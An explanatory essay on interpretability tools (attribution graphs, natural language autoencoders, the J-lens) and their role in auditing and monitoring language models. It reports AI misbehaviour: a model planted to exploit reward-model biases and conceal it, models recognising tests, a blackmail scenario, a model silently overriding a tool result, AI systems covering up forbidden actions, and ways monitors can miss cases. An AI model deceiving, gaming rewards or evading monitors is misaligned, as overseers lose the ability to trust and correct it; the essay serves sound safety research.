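Named parts should help more when there are no labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to select neurons in open models, based on the passages that most activate each neuron, automated descriptions of it, and the concepts it writes to the residual stream. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

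Beating a keyword search is a modest achievement, but it suggests that the neurons respond to more than particular words. The method can also be used to detect a new kind of harm as soon as someone can describe it, whereas a classifier needs examples first. It depends on the neurons' descriptions being roughly right, which is more plausible given Shone and Dunlap's finding that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once.

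The method in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) makes much more use of a parse. It builds an attribution graph for each step in a written chain of thought, then trains a classifier to distinguish the graphs of correct steps from those of incorrect ones. The classifier uses structural properties of the graphs, which might include how many latents take part or how strongly they connect, so it doesn't require an interpretation of any latent.

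The graph's structure predicts errors well, but the patterns that indicate errors differ between kinds of task, so splitting a computation into parts doesn't reveal a universal sign of bad reasoning. Orgad and colleagues found a similar problem with probes. The graph method also needs labelled steps, as a probe does.

The transcoder analysis has an advantage over a probe because its latents can be changed one at a time. Guided by the analysis, the researchers intervened on individual latents and corrected some of the model's faulty reasoning. This is evidence that the latents were involved in the errors, but the experiment needs a control. If a step must end in "true" or "false" and the model has it wrong, any disturbance that flips the answer will correct it. A convincing test would change other latents by the same amount and check that the original change doesn't make correct steps wrong.

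### Translating activations into sentences

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) compresses an activation and rebuilds it, like a sparse autoencoder, but uses ordinary text in place of latents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made each NLA from two copies of the model they studied. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation where a token's vector would go and writes a description of fewer than 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one the activation came from, and it predicts the original activation from this description alone.

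Training minimises the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the activation, z is the description and R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely when they lead to a smaller error. At first, untrained copies produced nonsense. The researchers therefore began by training both modules on Claude's summaries of the text before each activation, which was enough to explain 30 to 40 percent of the variance. Reinforcement learning raised this to between 60 and 80 percent.

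The loss doesn't require a description to be true. Suppose the activation for a red circle is (1, 0, 1, 0), and the reconstructor interprets words in the obvious way. "A red circle" rebuilds it exactly. "A red shape" produces (1, 0, ½, ½), which gives a squared error of 0.5, while "a red square" gives an error of 2. So training discourages a false claim about the shape more than it discourages leaving the shape out. But "a red circle in a child's drawing" adds no error if the reconstructor ignores the last four words. "A tomato" might also give a fairly low error, even if the text never mentions one.

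Real NLAs make both kinds of mistake. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call these mistakes confabulations and found them to be common. In one case, the verbalizer got the theme of a text about Korean historical records right but named a chronicle that the text didn't mention.

Even so, NLAs proved useful in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions mentioned the foreign language long before the model switched to it, and often before the prompt contained any plausible hint. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and later found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had been left in the original language.

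A more controlled test used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a fault that researchers had planted. They trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit most of these biases and hide that it was doing so. AI agents had to find the underlying cause. Some succeeded with an NLA, without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. Their latents revealed separate habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

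This comparison favours sentences over a fixed dictionary, at least when the dictionary comes from general text that doesn't mention the fault. In earlier work, agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the fictional documents. The NLA had a related advantage because its two modules began as copies of the faulty model, which had already learned from the documents. When it mentioned the Oxford study, it may have drawn partly on its own weights and not just on the activation. That is useful in an audit, which aims to find the cause, but it makes the result weaker evidence about what the activation contained.

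The NLA's success was also uneven. It didn't significantly increase the number of habits the agents found. The output of an NLA trained at a later layer mentioned specific biases but never reward models. Agents that could search only the early training documents, which included the fictional study, did well without an NLA.

### Reading single words with the J-lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026, produces words instead of sentences. A Jacobian is a table of slopes that show how much a small change in each number of the activation changes each number of a later result. The J-lens averages these tables over many token positions to get one matrix per layer, which turns an activation into a ranking of the words it tends to promote.

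Averaging makes the lens simple but sensitive to noise. If the slopes that connect one number to "rabbit" are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 at three positions and −9 at a fourth, very noisy position, the average is −1.5, which has the wrong sign. To address this, Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++ lens groups similar activations, computes a separate average for each group, and learns how much weight to give each average. In practice, it mostly discards groups that produce poor readings, which in the example would bring the slope back to 1.0. In their tests, the new lens more reliably revealed the intermediate results that a model used in its reasoning.

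The lens picks up only a small part of an activation. According to Anthropic, the patterns it reveals, together called the J-space, are smaller in magnitude than other representations. Their share of the variance is smaller still, because variance depends on squared length. For example, a pattern a fifth as long as the whole activation, and at right angles to the rest, would account for only 4 percent of the activation's squared length.

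These small patterns matter for some tasks. Once "France" appears in Claude's J-space, the model can use it to recall the capital, the currency or the continent. When researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still conversed normally but lost what they describe as its higher-order cognitive functions. *J-Space*, an explainer on the Hugging Face website, reports that blocking one route for a fact about Spanish likewise interfered with explicit reports and flexible reasoning but left automatic language processing intact.

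A monitor based on the J-lens could therefore catch a false intermediate result in deliberate reasoning but miss a false fact that the model recalls automatically. A list of words also doesn't show how the concepts go together, such as which colour goes with which shape. A sentence from an NLA can show this, but the sentence might be false.

### Catching a false description

Claims about the input are the easiest to check, because the researcher can read the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked such claims and found that broad themes were more accurate than named people or alleged quotations. Claims that reappeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

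Researchers can also use the reconstructor to check a claim. If deleting the claim from a description doesn't make the reconstruction worse, the claim wasn't contributing anything. In the toy example, deleting "circle" raises the error from 0 to 0.5, but deleting "in a child's drawing" leaves it at 0. On average, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But the results were too noisy to establish whether an individual claim was true, and a false but related claim, like the tomato, can help the reconstruction.

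More worryingly, the two modules could develop a private code, in which the wording carries information that a reader can't see. To test this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning, though longer training could still produce a code.

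Claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to check because there is no text to compare them with. One important case is whether a model represents its situation as a test, since it may then behave differently than in normal use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should affect this representation and checked whether the descriptions changed accordingly. References to testing increased when the researchers steered the activations towards "this is a test" and decreased when they steered them away. They also tended to decrease when Claude rewrote the test prompts to look more realistic.

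The researchers took 50 random tokens from each response and counted a transcript as positive if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. This rule flagged two of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding sessions, and both were about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven where the model never wrote that it was being tested. These results make it unlikely that the descriptions are entirely made up.

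The percentages themselves are less informative. If each description had an independent 0.1 percent chance of a false mention, the rule would flag about 5 percent of transcripts by accident. The rule can also miss real cases: in a scenario that tempted Claude to commit blackmail, the NLA detected thoughts of being tested less often than Claude wrote about them. The researchers recommend using the measure only to compare conditions.

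Researchers can test a description by editing it and checking whether the edit changes the model's behaviour as expected. When Claude began a rhyme that would naturally end in "rabbit", researchers replaced the rabbit and its carrots in the description with a mouse and cheese. They converted both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's state. This changed the rhyme in the intended way about half the time. In another test, they replaced "reward" with "penalty", and Claude became more likely to give an odd number when even numbers earned a reward. This is better evidence, because the edited words didn't include the new answer. Neither test shows that every claim in a description is true.

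### What a parse adds

After detecting an error, a researcher needs to find its source. In one of the audit's examples, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it used the tool. An attribution graph supported this. It showed that a latent for "ends with 91" was active early on and outweighed the latent for "ends in 92" that came from the tool's result.

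A probe for false answers might not have flagged this case, because 491 was correct, and it wouldn't have explained it. The fault was in how the model reported the tool's result. The graph showed the competing parts, so a researcher could try to repair the behaviour by weakening one of them. With a probe, the only obvious intervention is to change the activation along the probe's direction, which the network may not use.

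Parts can also help find faults that nobody has labelled. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They tested this on models with planted faults, including backdoors and harmful behaviour that had spread beyond the narrow task used in training. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour.

They also examined "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead, in some cases through a mechanism that resembled a backdoor. A model can score low on a test of the knowledge whether it has been removed or hidden, so examining the model's parts revealed something that its output didn't.

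But researchers can sometimes locate a fault or discover a new one without first listing the model's units. They used the NLA's sentences to find the bad training data behind the language switching. In the tool example, the graph added a second, independent account of the mechanism, which is valuable mainly because descriptions in words are often wrong. Graphs can also be incomplete. Ameisen and colleagues' graphs left almost everything unexplained when someone disguised a malicious request with odd spelling, and a monitor has to handle such requests.

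### Anthropic's move towards monitoring

By the end of 2026, the two best-known industry teams had lowered the priority of complete decomposition. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and others at Google DeepMind described a shift from ambitious reverse engineering to problems they could try to solve directly. Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). The Anthropic team had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to descriptions of models at other levels of abstraction.

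One reason is that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models do. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As this continues, monitors that read only text will miss more. Another reason is that AI systems have already attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what led to a model's decision, and they can't wait for a complete theory.

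Practical success also influenced the change. Researchers have struggled to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, but have had more success translating its internal activity into text. Monitors based on these translation tools now run in Anthropic's production systems, though Lindsey says the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This fits the evidence from the NLAs, whose descriptions can help guide an investigation but are too often wrong in detail to clear a model of suspicion.
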